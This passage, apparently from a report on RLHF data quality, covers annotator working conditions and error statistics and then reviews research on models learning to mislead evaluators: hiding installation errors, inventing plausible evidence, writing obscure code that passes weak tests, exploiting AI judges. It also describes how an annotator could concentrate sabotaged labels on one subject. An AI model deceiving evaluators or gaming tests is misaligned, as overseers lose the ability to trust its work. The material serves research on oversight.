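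Reported pay differs by a factor of about 300. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that the vendor GlobalLogic paid US workers $16 to $21 an hour to rate the output of Google's AI. The outsourcing firm Sama paid some Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax to review toxic text for OpenAI, according to a 2023 Time investigation cited by the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

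### Time limits and unclear targets

Between April and July 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, gives a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for this time. A quarter relied on public assistance.

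Many vendors attach an "average estimated time" to each task. Of the 69% of respondents who had to meet these times, more than half thought they were often too short for accurate work. A former annotator on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. On some projects, a task expired if the annotator exceeded the maximum time, and the annotator earned nothing for it.

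A person who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read two 500-word answers once. With a five-minute limit, that leaves one minute to check facts, compare the answers and explain the choice. Most people would then judge by what they can see at a glance, such as length, layout or a confident tone. Haste is therefore likely to bias annotators in the same direction, which is worse for training than random errors would be.

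Half of the respondents also called the requirements for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear. One GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers she saw. On Outlier, someone without business expertise marked down a business specialist's answer. When the specialist appealed, managers advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of resolving the appeal.

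Google used to encourage workers to skip answers that required expertise they lacked. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, which probably affects the labels directly. A worker with no medical training may understand only the prose of a medical answer, so a fluent wrong answer can score well. Futurism quotes a worker who felt pressured to work faster while handling text about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

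The survey has weaknesses. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Some of the percentages do not add up. The report gives 86% as the share who worried often or sometimes about meeting their financial responsibilities, but its separate figures, 63% often and 26% sometimes, total 89%. Respondents included search raters and content writers as well as people who compare chatbot answers. Google says that its raters' scores help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, bad ratings there would distort Google's tests but not its training data.

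More importantly, the survey recorded workers' opinions of their own accuracy, not their actual accuracy. It is good evidence that annotators have reasons to hurry, but it doesn't show how many labels are wrong as a result. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) argues that the companies buying annotations also undermine data quality through the way they design and manage the tasks.

### Psychological harm

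To train a model to recognise descriptions of abuse, a developer first needs people to read and classify such descriptions. In *Graphic Content And Exploitive Wages*, Ali (2023) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who called this classification a necessary step towards keeping violent and sexual material out of training data. Sama's workers in Kenya read tens of thousands of passages for this purpose, including detailed accounts of murder, rape and the sexual abuse of children. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the work left them with trauma. Sama later ended its partnership with OpenAI.

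Conditions in the United States can be similar. A worker at Telus, another vendor, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of "seeing videos of people dying, cats being tortured nonstop" and feared that opting out would leave them without work. Seventy per cent of respondents had received a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their jobs if they refused to sign. Employers offered no mental health support to 62% of respondents, and only 1% had a limit on how long they spent with such material.

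Psychological strain is a serious harm to the workers whether or not it affects their labels. The evidence that it also lowers the quality of preference labels is much weaker. Sama's workers were labelling text for a filter, not comparing chatbot answers, and most public research on psychological strain concerns content moderation or similar work.

Distressing material can also change who does the labelling. One interviewed worker, a former victims' advocate, always signed up for sensitive tasks, while others leave those queues as soon as they can. The people who judge answers about suicide may therefore be unrepresentative of the panel, even if the developer balanced it carefully.

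### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose that 80% of attentive annotators prefer one answer to another, but that a quarter of all labels are random clicks. The random clicks split evenly, so the recorded preference is

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%

When the share of labels favoring the better answer falls from 80% to 72.5%, the score gap under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.725/0.275) = 0.97. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, but by a smaller margin. The developer also needs about 2.2 times as many labels to identify the better answer with the same confidence.

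Random clicks shrink the gap most when preferences are strong. If 99% of attentive annotators reject instructions for making a weapon, the gap should be 4.60. If a quarter of clicks are random, it drops to 1.88, a loss of almost 60%, compared with 30% in the first example. Even a unanimous preference could not produce a gap above 1.95. Training harder can restore the typical gap, but the gap in the clearest cases will still be too small.

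Collecting several labels for the same comparison improves accuracy if the annotators err independently. With three such annotators, each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two in another 38.4%, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five, the vote is right 94.2% of the time. If the annotators all make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 80% no matter how many are added.

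Real annotators presumably fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of this table, all three get the same tenth of the items wrong, and their remaining errors are independent:

| How three annotators err, each 80% accurate | Two of them agree | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 89.6% |
| Half of each person's errors shared | 82% | 86.9% |
| All errors shared | 100% | 80% |

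Agreement rises down the table while accuracy falls. A manager who judged these three teams by how often their members agreed would reward the least accurate one. In the middle case, even a thousand annotators could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

Annotators make the same errors partly because they read the same guidelines and work under the same time pressure. Casper and colleagues point out that paying per example encourages people to cut corners, and that common misconceptions or the wording of a task can lead many annotators to the same wrong choice.

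In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how much information a large workforce loses when its members resemble one another:

D = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of annotators in a group, such as one vendor's office, and ρ measures how alike their judgements are, from 0 for independent people to 1 for identical ones. With groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, D is 20.9. Dividing 1,000 annotators by 20.9 gives 48, so the workforce provides roughly as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured ρ for RLHF annotators, and 0.1 is an illustrative value. The formula shows that a developer with 1,000 annotators can be far less certain of their average judgement than the headcount suggests, but it doesn't show whether that average is right.

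### When annotators ask a chatbot

Annotators who consult the same chatbot pick up the same errors. In an early measurement, Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on one summarising task had used a language model. Casper and colleagues cited this work when they warned that handing tasks to chatbots defeats the purpose of human oversight. A chatbot saves more time on writing a summary than on clicking the better of two answers, so the rate for preference labels may be lower. But current projects often ask annotators for written critiques, model answers and checklists, which a chatbot can easily generate.

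By 2026, vendors were routinely disciplining workers for using AI to do their work. Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two said that vendors had removed people for using AI, and one of the three said it happened "all the time". Another person shared what appeared to be a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, told him that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it removes offenders immediately. These accounts show that some workers use AI and that vendors punish it, but not how often either happens.

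An internal document for OpenAI's projects tells reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector to catch annotators who use AI, because "They are not reliable." It also forbids reviewers to use AI, even for translation or grammar. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion, and they judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". They may not tell an annotator what made them suspicious, since that would help annotators hide their use of AI.

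Keeping the signs of cheating secret makes cheating harder to disguise, but it also makes it hard for workers to answer a false accusation. An honest worker who is fast and writes stiffly could show several of the signs. When the task is only to choose between A and B, there is no writing to inspect.

Andrew Lauzon, who rated Google's AI for another vendor, GlobalLogic, told More Perfect Union that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's own model, when they did not know something, and then move on. AWU-CWA and TechEquity repeat his account. If Google trains on such ratings, it treats Gemini's mistakes as answers that humans approved. Raters who consulted Gemini would also agree closely with each other, even when it was wrong.

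### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of shared error. They suggest that annotators under prolonged strain, a condition they call "rater state", may judge differently than when they are rested. They predict that strained annotators will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. The strain could come from earlier shifts spent on abusive content or from distressing prompts in the preference work itself.

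Their arithmetic shows why a modest effect would matter. Suppose strained annotators produce 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the score gap grows from zero to 0.12. At β = 10, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the validating answer by 3.3, so an answer that the starting model gave half the time now appears 77% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would give a more precise estimate of the 53% but would not move it back to 50%.

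Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that any of this happens. They chose the 20% and the 15 points for illustration, and they acknowledge that a chatbot could be warm and validating for other reasons. For example, a company may want one because people enjoy talking to it. Testing their central prediction, that annotators increasingly prefer validating answers as their exposure to distressing content builds up, requires records that only developers and vendors hold.

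One proposed audit lets outsiders test a finished model. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline cases between emotional support and refusal. The auditor samples at least five answers to each prompt, then measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears and the ratio of validating sentences to sentences that redirect the user to help. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be strong on the distress prompts and near normal on the neutral ones. Equal warmth across all prompts would favour the simpler explanation that training rewards a pleasant tone.

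A planned pilot would apply the measures to three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model: after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and after training on verifiable rewards. The pilot could show that the measures work, but it could not link its findings to tired annotators, partly because another model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3's newly generated comparisons.

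A vendor could test the hypothesis more directly by randomising the order of annotators' tasks, so that some judge a given comparison before a block of distressing material and others after it. If the two groups made similar choices, strain within a session would be an unlikely cause of bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments with induced stress, which they note would need ethical review. Reordering existing tasks would add no exposure to distressing material, but it would not detect strain that builds up over months.

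### Test items with known answers

The standard way to catch careless annotators is to mix items with known answers into their queues. Telus, for instance, rates its annotators every week on quality-control tasks.

On a test of 20 comparisons with a pass mark of 16, someone who clicks at random has a 0.6% chance of passing, and a careful annotator who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance. The test is much worse at catching people who are careless only some of the time. If the careful annotator starts clicking at random on a quarter of the tasks, their accuracy drops to 80%, but they still have a 63% chance of passing. Combining several weeks of test results would expose the drop.

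Test items also let a developer correct for random clicks. If they show that a share ε of labels is random, the attentive preference is

p = (recorded preference − ε/2) / (1 − ε)

With the earlier numbers, (0.725 − 0.125) / 0.75 gives the original 80%. No such correction exists for shared errors, because the developer would have to know which way they skew the labels.

Checking annotators against an answer key requires items with a defensible answer, so it works for arithmetic, citations and explicit rules but not for contested values. The scores also depend on who wrote the key. If that person prefers evasive answers, annotators who don't will get lower scores. Once annotators recognise the test items, their scores are a poor measure of the rest of their work.

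### Duplicate labels and agreement

Having several people label the same comparison catches individual mistakes but costs more. Three labels each on 10,000 comparisons cost as much as single labels on 30,000, which would cover more kinds of prompt. A sensible compromise is to get a second label on a random tenth of the comparisons to measure disagreement, then buy extra labels for any comparisons where a mistake would be dangerous.

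Raw agreement needs a correction for luck. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two annotators agree on 75% of comparisons, about the pass mark in OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.5. If they are equally accurate and make errors independently, each must be right about 85% of the time.

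Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. Two people who each mark 90% of answers as safe would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, and they may disagree about most of the unsafe answers, which are the most important ones to identify.

Low agreement can come from vague guidelines, careless annotators or differences in values. Reading the disputed comparisons usually shows which, and asking the annotators for their reasons is even better. A sudden rise in agreement is also suspicious, because annotators who relied on the same popular chatbot would tend to give the same answers. Setting a single pass mark for agreement makes high agreement even more misleading, because it gives annotators a reason to guess what others will choose.

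### Timing checks and second review

A label that arrives in ten seconds for two long answers is almost certainly careless. Timing checks catch such labels easily, and speed is one of the signs OpenAI's reviewers look for. However, these checks miss anyone who chooses at random and waits before submitting. They can also flag a specialist who spots a mistake immediately, so a fast label should lead to a closer look, not an automatic suspension. Almost a third of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had been suspended, most of them without pay, and some never learned why.

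A minimum time per task lets vendors catch labelers who don't read the material. If a vendor also enforces a short deadline, more labelers will skip the reading to meet it.

Vendors can monitor annotators even more closely, but this carries legal risks. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over tracking and biometric checks on Outlier. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale AI replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

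A reviewer can catch errors that a timer misses, such as a broken rule or an explanation that contradicts the label. But reviewers follow the same guidelines as annotators, so they tend to approve the errors those guidelines cause. They may also go along with the annotator's label if they see it first. Blind review prevents this by having reviewers label the comparison themselves before they see the annotator's choice. On specialist topics, a reviewer with less expertise than the annotator can replace a good label with a bad one, as the business specialist on Outlier complained. Letting annotators appeal would catch some of these cases, provided someone reads the appeals.

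### Pay and workload limits

Better working conditions remove some of the reasons people produce bad labels, while most checks look for those labels afterwards. A vendor can pay by the hour, pay for waiting and training, and let people skip a task they don't understand without losing money. It can also limit time on distressing material. Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed, suggests moving people off such work after six to twelve months at most, with no cut in pay.

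These measures would help the workers even if no label improved. How much they improve labels is unknown, but any large vendor could find out at little cost by randomly assigning annotators to five-minute and ten-minute limits, then comparing their results on test items and on a blind sample of ordinary work. If the longer limit halved the error rate, that result would probably persuade a purchasing department faster than a moral argument would.

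Good pay only partly protects label quality. It attracts skilled people, but also applicants who want the money and will use a chatbot to do the work. Well-paid annotators can also produce poor labels if their instructions are bad. Hourly pay can encourage slow work, just as pay per task encourages haste, so a vendor would still need to check the labels. Casper and colleagues class the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental, since every budget is limited.

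### Audits and relabelling

In an audit, new annotators relabel a random sample without seeing the original choices. If they work carefully on 400 comparisons and find 10% of the labels wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Checking only suspicious labels finds more mistakes per hour but can't give an overall error rate.

In an audit, who relabels the data matters as much as how many labels they check. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that testing a reward model against labels from the same workforce that labelled its training data hides any error the whole workforce shares. Auditors should therefore come from another vendor, have more time than the original labellers, and be specialists when the subject is technical. They should also check whether labellers' preferences drift during long sessions or shift suddenly when a vendor changes its rules, which requires records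 of when each person worked and on what. Even then, an audit will miss errors that careful people cannot see.

Outsiders can do some of this with public preference datasets. Relabelling every pair is expensive, so an auditor might train several reward models on the data and ask people to recheck the labels to which the models assign the lowest probability. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs has 10,000 wrong labels, and the 5,000 pairs with the lowest-probability labels include 3,000 of them. Rechecking 5% of the data would then remove 30% of the errors.

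The remaining errors would be harder to detect. If most annotators preferred the longer answer whether or not it was better, the reward models learned the same preference, so their scores match the mistaken labels. An auditor also needs a random sample and pairs built to expose a suspected habit, such as a short correct answer next to a long wrong one.

If a new label differs from the old one because the second panel has different values, the auditor should keep both labels. Relabelling with a model is faster, but the new labels will reflect the model's preferences. Public datasets often lack reliable annotator identifiers and almost never record working conditions, so an auditor may find a pattern of errors without being able to trace it to a vendor, a deadline or a bad instruction. Correcting a dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it unless their developers retrain them.

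## Handling answers that annotators cannot judge reliably

An attentive, well-paid annotator can still reward a bad answer if nothing on the screen shows what is wrong with it. Researchers met this problem in 2017, in the project that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They were also training a simulated robot to grasp objects, with annotators judging its attempts from video. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The team added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to see that the hand was not holding the object.

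Annotators approved of clips that looked like grasping, and training made such clips more common, although nobody had asked for a trick. The same problem can occur with text whenever checking an answer takes more time or knowledge than the annotator has.

### What annotators see and what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this into a formal account. An annotator sees observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the full course of events s, and judges by the value they expect:

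apparent value of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of what happened, and the sum runs over everything that could have happened. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the apparent value, so training maximises the apparent value.

In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software and the annotator reads the log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages, so an empty log means that it either tried nothing or hid a failure. Suppose installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and no attempt 0. If the annotator thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, they value it at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

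| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1 |

Training rewards the model for hiding the errors, although showing them is better. This incentive would disappear only if the annotator thought there was more than an 80% chance that a failure was hidden behind an empty log, because the log would then look worse than an error message.

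Lang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive inflation". Too much suspicion causes the opposite fault, "overjustification", in which the model sacrifices real performance to look good. An annotator who assumes that a silent log means no work was done will teach the model to print long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that the best-looking policies show at least one of the two faults whenever they differ from the truly best ones. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

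One remedy is to build the annotator's beliefs into the reward model. In four tests with a simulated annotator, this produced the best policy three times, once by luck, while ordinary training never did. It failed in a version of the installation task because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a developer cannot learn from the labels how the annotator values the difference. The developer would also have to know what each annotator believes about events they did not see. Showing annotators the suppressed error messages would usually be easier.

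### Confident answers hide errors

With written answers, the annotator often has the whole text but not the means to check it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told five models to answer in different tones and hid these instructions from the annotators. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, with instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found errors in these shares of answers:

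| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most there. The researchers' sample had only about 60 answers per tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and could be chance. The gap between the researchers and the crowd workers is too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they do not claim that their own marks are strictly unbiased.

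Other annotators rated the same answers for overall quality, and these ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). In a related experiment, a factual error lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal did. A reward model trained on such ratings can therefore learn to reward a confident tone. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

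### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes a model better at misleading people. They used two tasks:

- In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes and the passage to decide which option was right.
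- In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 problems.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set, because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

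| Training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. The false-positive rate, shown in the last column, rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

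The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the inventions were more plausible and its arguments no longer switched from one option to the other. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on the few tests they had themselves. One program passed all of these tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, though its flaws were easier to spot.

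On programming, evaluators spent slightly longer checking the model's work after it was trained (558 seconds against 540 before), so they had not become lazier. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model misled evaluators far less, so the problem came from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

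They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had been almost perfect at spotting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained another model to produce.

### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied two narrow tasks, evaluators of similar skill and simple right-or-wrong verdicts. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found more serious problems in the code. During training, the reading model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, which was too little to work out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the story, so they could not check answers against it. As a result, the reading model could seldom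 learn to answer correctly and could learn almost nothing except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then re-ran the Chatbot Arena setting with full stories, a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. With the shortened stories, the newer model stayed close to chance, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

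This re-run covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming setting had milder versions of the same faults. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic design, since people can't check long sources either. This is only partly convincing, because their evaluators had only three minutes with the passage, but the reward models had no access to it.

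The finding that people approved more wrong answers still stands, because real evaluators judged real outputs. But it is now weak evidence that a well-built training process has the same effect, and the size of the effect is probably due in large part to the missing text. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general danger, which they say has already appeared in products trained on users' own feedback. Their results also suggest a simple check before training, which is to confirm that the policy has enough information to answer correctly and that the reward model has enough to tell whether an answer is correct.

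*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found evidence consistent with the original result. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect score of 5 to more than 80%, but it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements. These findings do not show how often the largest commercial models of 2026 mislead their annotators. To measure that, outsiders would need versions from before and after preference training, and companies with closed models rarely provide both.

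### Experts, time and tools

Specialists given more time can catch errors that take knowledge or patience to find, but they still miss many. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors from the pool that trains ChatGPT review code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically took about 50 minutes per review. AI systems still caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the shortness of the human reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

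Time is also a constraint. At 50 minutes each, the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's comparison stage would have taken 27,500 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. Better tools can be cheaper than better annotators. For example, the white lines in the robot video cost almost nothing and helped everyone who watched it.

### AI critics

OpenAI's CriticGPT model comments on another model's answer, attaching each comment to a quoted passage. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT on these rankings with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert.

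On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI also ran the model on ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When the model reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second annotators did so in 6% of cases. Some of the gap may not reflect real errors, because the 24% covers only answers the model had criticized, and reading a critique may itself lead annotators to give lower ratings.

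A critic model makes up for annotators' limited attention and knowledge, but it also reports bugs that don't exist. Critiques that list more problems are more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited the critic's comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, though still more than contractors working without it. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce their own consistent biases. They also did not test whether labels made with a critic lead to a better final model, because the experiment would have been too expensive.

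### How much of the AI's opinion to show

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that annotators who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures this as false trust, the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. False trust was very high among people who saw only an argument for the AI's answer and lowest among those who saw the points for and against it.

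In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to divide the work between people and AI. They had crowd workers and an AI fact-checker with a search engine judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for their majority votes, so overall accuracy alone would favour using the AI without people.

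However, the fact-checker answered each question up to 50 times, and the share of those answers that agreed gave a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while majority votes among the people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just these sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Help from the fact-checker raised it further, to 91.3%, but only when people saw its search results and quoted evidence without its verdict. Showing the verdict, explanation and confidence score led people to rely on the fact-checker too much. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse. A developer who adopts such a tool would therefore need to keep testing it on items with known answers.

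### Debate

In a debate, one AI system explains an answer and a second criticises the explanation. They take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and a person or another model decides which was more convincing. Gipiškis and colleagues list debate as an experimental control and note that developers can use the verdicts as a training signal. The annotator only has to recognise a flaw that an opponent has pointed out, instead of finding it alone.

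Debate works if a true objection is easier to defend than a false one. A debater who can quote the passage has an advantage over one who is making things up, but if neither side can prove its point, the judge can only choose the better speaker. Results so far are mixed. Jain and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. McAleese and colleagues add that most of the tests used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read, a task quite unlike reviewing a company's code or a treatment plan.

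### AI feedback from written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaces many of the human labels. The model drafts a reply to a harmful request, criticises the draft against a written principle, and revises it. Anthropic trains the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become preference labels. In the original version, people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The rubrics and rule-based rewards that developers use now descend from this idea but replace its broad principles with narrower questions.

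An AI judge does not tire or rush to meet deadlines, and using one spares people from reading thousands of descriptions of abuse. The principles it applies can also be inspected, unlike an annotator's private standards. But Gipiškis and colleagues list a "self-preference bias", in which a model favours its own writing over that of people or other models. They also warn that a judge may favour a particular political stance, and that a model in training can find and exploit its judge's weaknesses. A model that judges its own answers during training, as DeepSeek's does, is probably the most exposed to self-preference.

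Asking the same judge many times doesn't solve this. Google DeepMind's fact-checker took a majority vote over as many as 50 attempts and was still wrong on about 40% of the sentences that were hard for it. Judges from different developers may share fewer mistakes, though models trained on much the same web text will still share some. A developer can also test a judge for biases, for example by swapping the order of two answers or rewriting one in the judge's own style without changing its content; if the verdict changes, the judge is rewarding something other than quality.

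### Verifiable rewards

A confident tone doesn't affect the result of a unit test or proof checker. These checks can still accept a wrong answer, though, and training then rewards it as much as a right one. The choice of tests therefore matters. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests produced programs that fooled people, while using the full set, an average of 34 tests per problem, made the programs better.

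The effect of a gap in the tests depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 20% of attempts and a wrong program that passes the tests in another 5%. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor, so four in five passing programs are still correct. Under strong optimisation almost all programs pass, so accuracy rises from 20% to about 80%, but the share of undetected wrong programs also rises, from 5% to about 20%.

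On a harder problem, the model might write a correct program once in 1,000 attempts and an incorrect program that passes the tests once in 100. After the same training, ten in eleven programs would be wrong, and all of them would get perfect scores. Tests are therefore least reliable on tasks that the model can barely do, which are often the ones that developers most want it to learn.

Developers can reduce the problem by writing more tests, keeping some out of training and having people read a sample of the programs that pass, though this last step again relies on human judgement. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of wrong answers that pass automatic checks, AI models ran the experiments and drafted the text, while a person made every ruling on individual tasks in the audit. Proof checkers are much stricter than unit tests, but a person still has to confirm that the formal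 statement means what the mathematician intended.

### Where human labels are still needed

Some questions, such as whether a letter of condolence is comforting or a joke is funny, are about people's reactions. No test can settle them, and an AI judge can only predict what people would say. Its predictions may be good, but a developer can find that out only by asking people.

Most of the alternatives also depend on human labels. Google DeepMind measured its fact-checker against correct answers supplied by careful raters. Contractors wrote the bugs that trained CriticGPT, and people working without a time limit designed the programming tests. Extra time and expertise are best spent on these labels, because so many automatic scores depend on them. Lang and colleagues mention a similar compromise for annotators who see only part of the work, combining a few expensive judgements based on full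 information with many cheap ones based on less.

Annotators should also be able to say that they can't tell. OpenAI's code reviewers could decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, mostly because the tasks were broken or not in English. Wen and colleagues let their evaluators answer "not sure" but set the payments to discourage that answer. When an annotator can't tell which of two answers is better, a developer can keep the label out of the training data and send the pair to a specialist.

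## Protecting labels and data from sabotage and leaks

A contractor who has worked on models for various AI companies told Cox in September 2026 that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. The rest of the time they chose at random. Because hundreds of other people were rating too, they were "not sure how much of a difference it actually makes."

One annotator who sabotages labels probably does little damage if the bad labels are scattered. In a pool of 40 annotators who share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the labels. Suppose that honest annotators pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and that one of the 40 always picks the worse. The share of labels favoring the better answer falls to 0.975 × 80% = 78%, and the reward model's score gap between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 1.27. In a pool of 400, the gap would hardly change.

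The same annotator could do far more damage by concentrating on one subject. Suppose a dataset of 40,000 comparisons includes 400 honest comparisons about one medicine, of which 320 are right. If the saboteur spends all 1,000 of their labels on that medicine, only 320 of the 1,400 labels favour the better answer. The reward model then learns the opposite of what the honest annotators think, while the dataset's overall figures look almost normal.

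### Who can corrupt labels

An annotator needs some control over the subject to do this. Anthropic's annotators had that control in 2022 because they wrote their own prompts and then judged the answers. An annotator who only receives pairs of answers chosen by others has to wait for a pair on the right subject.

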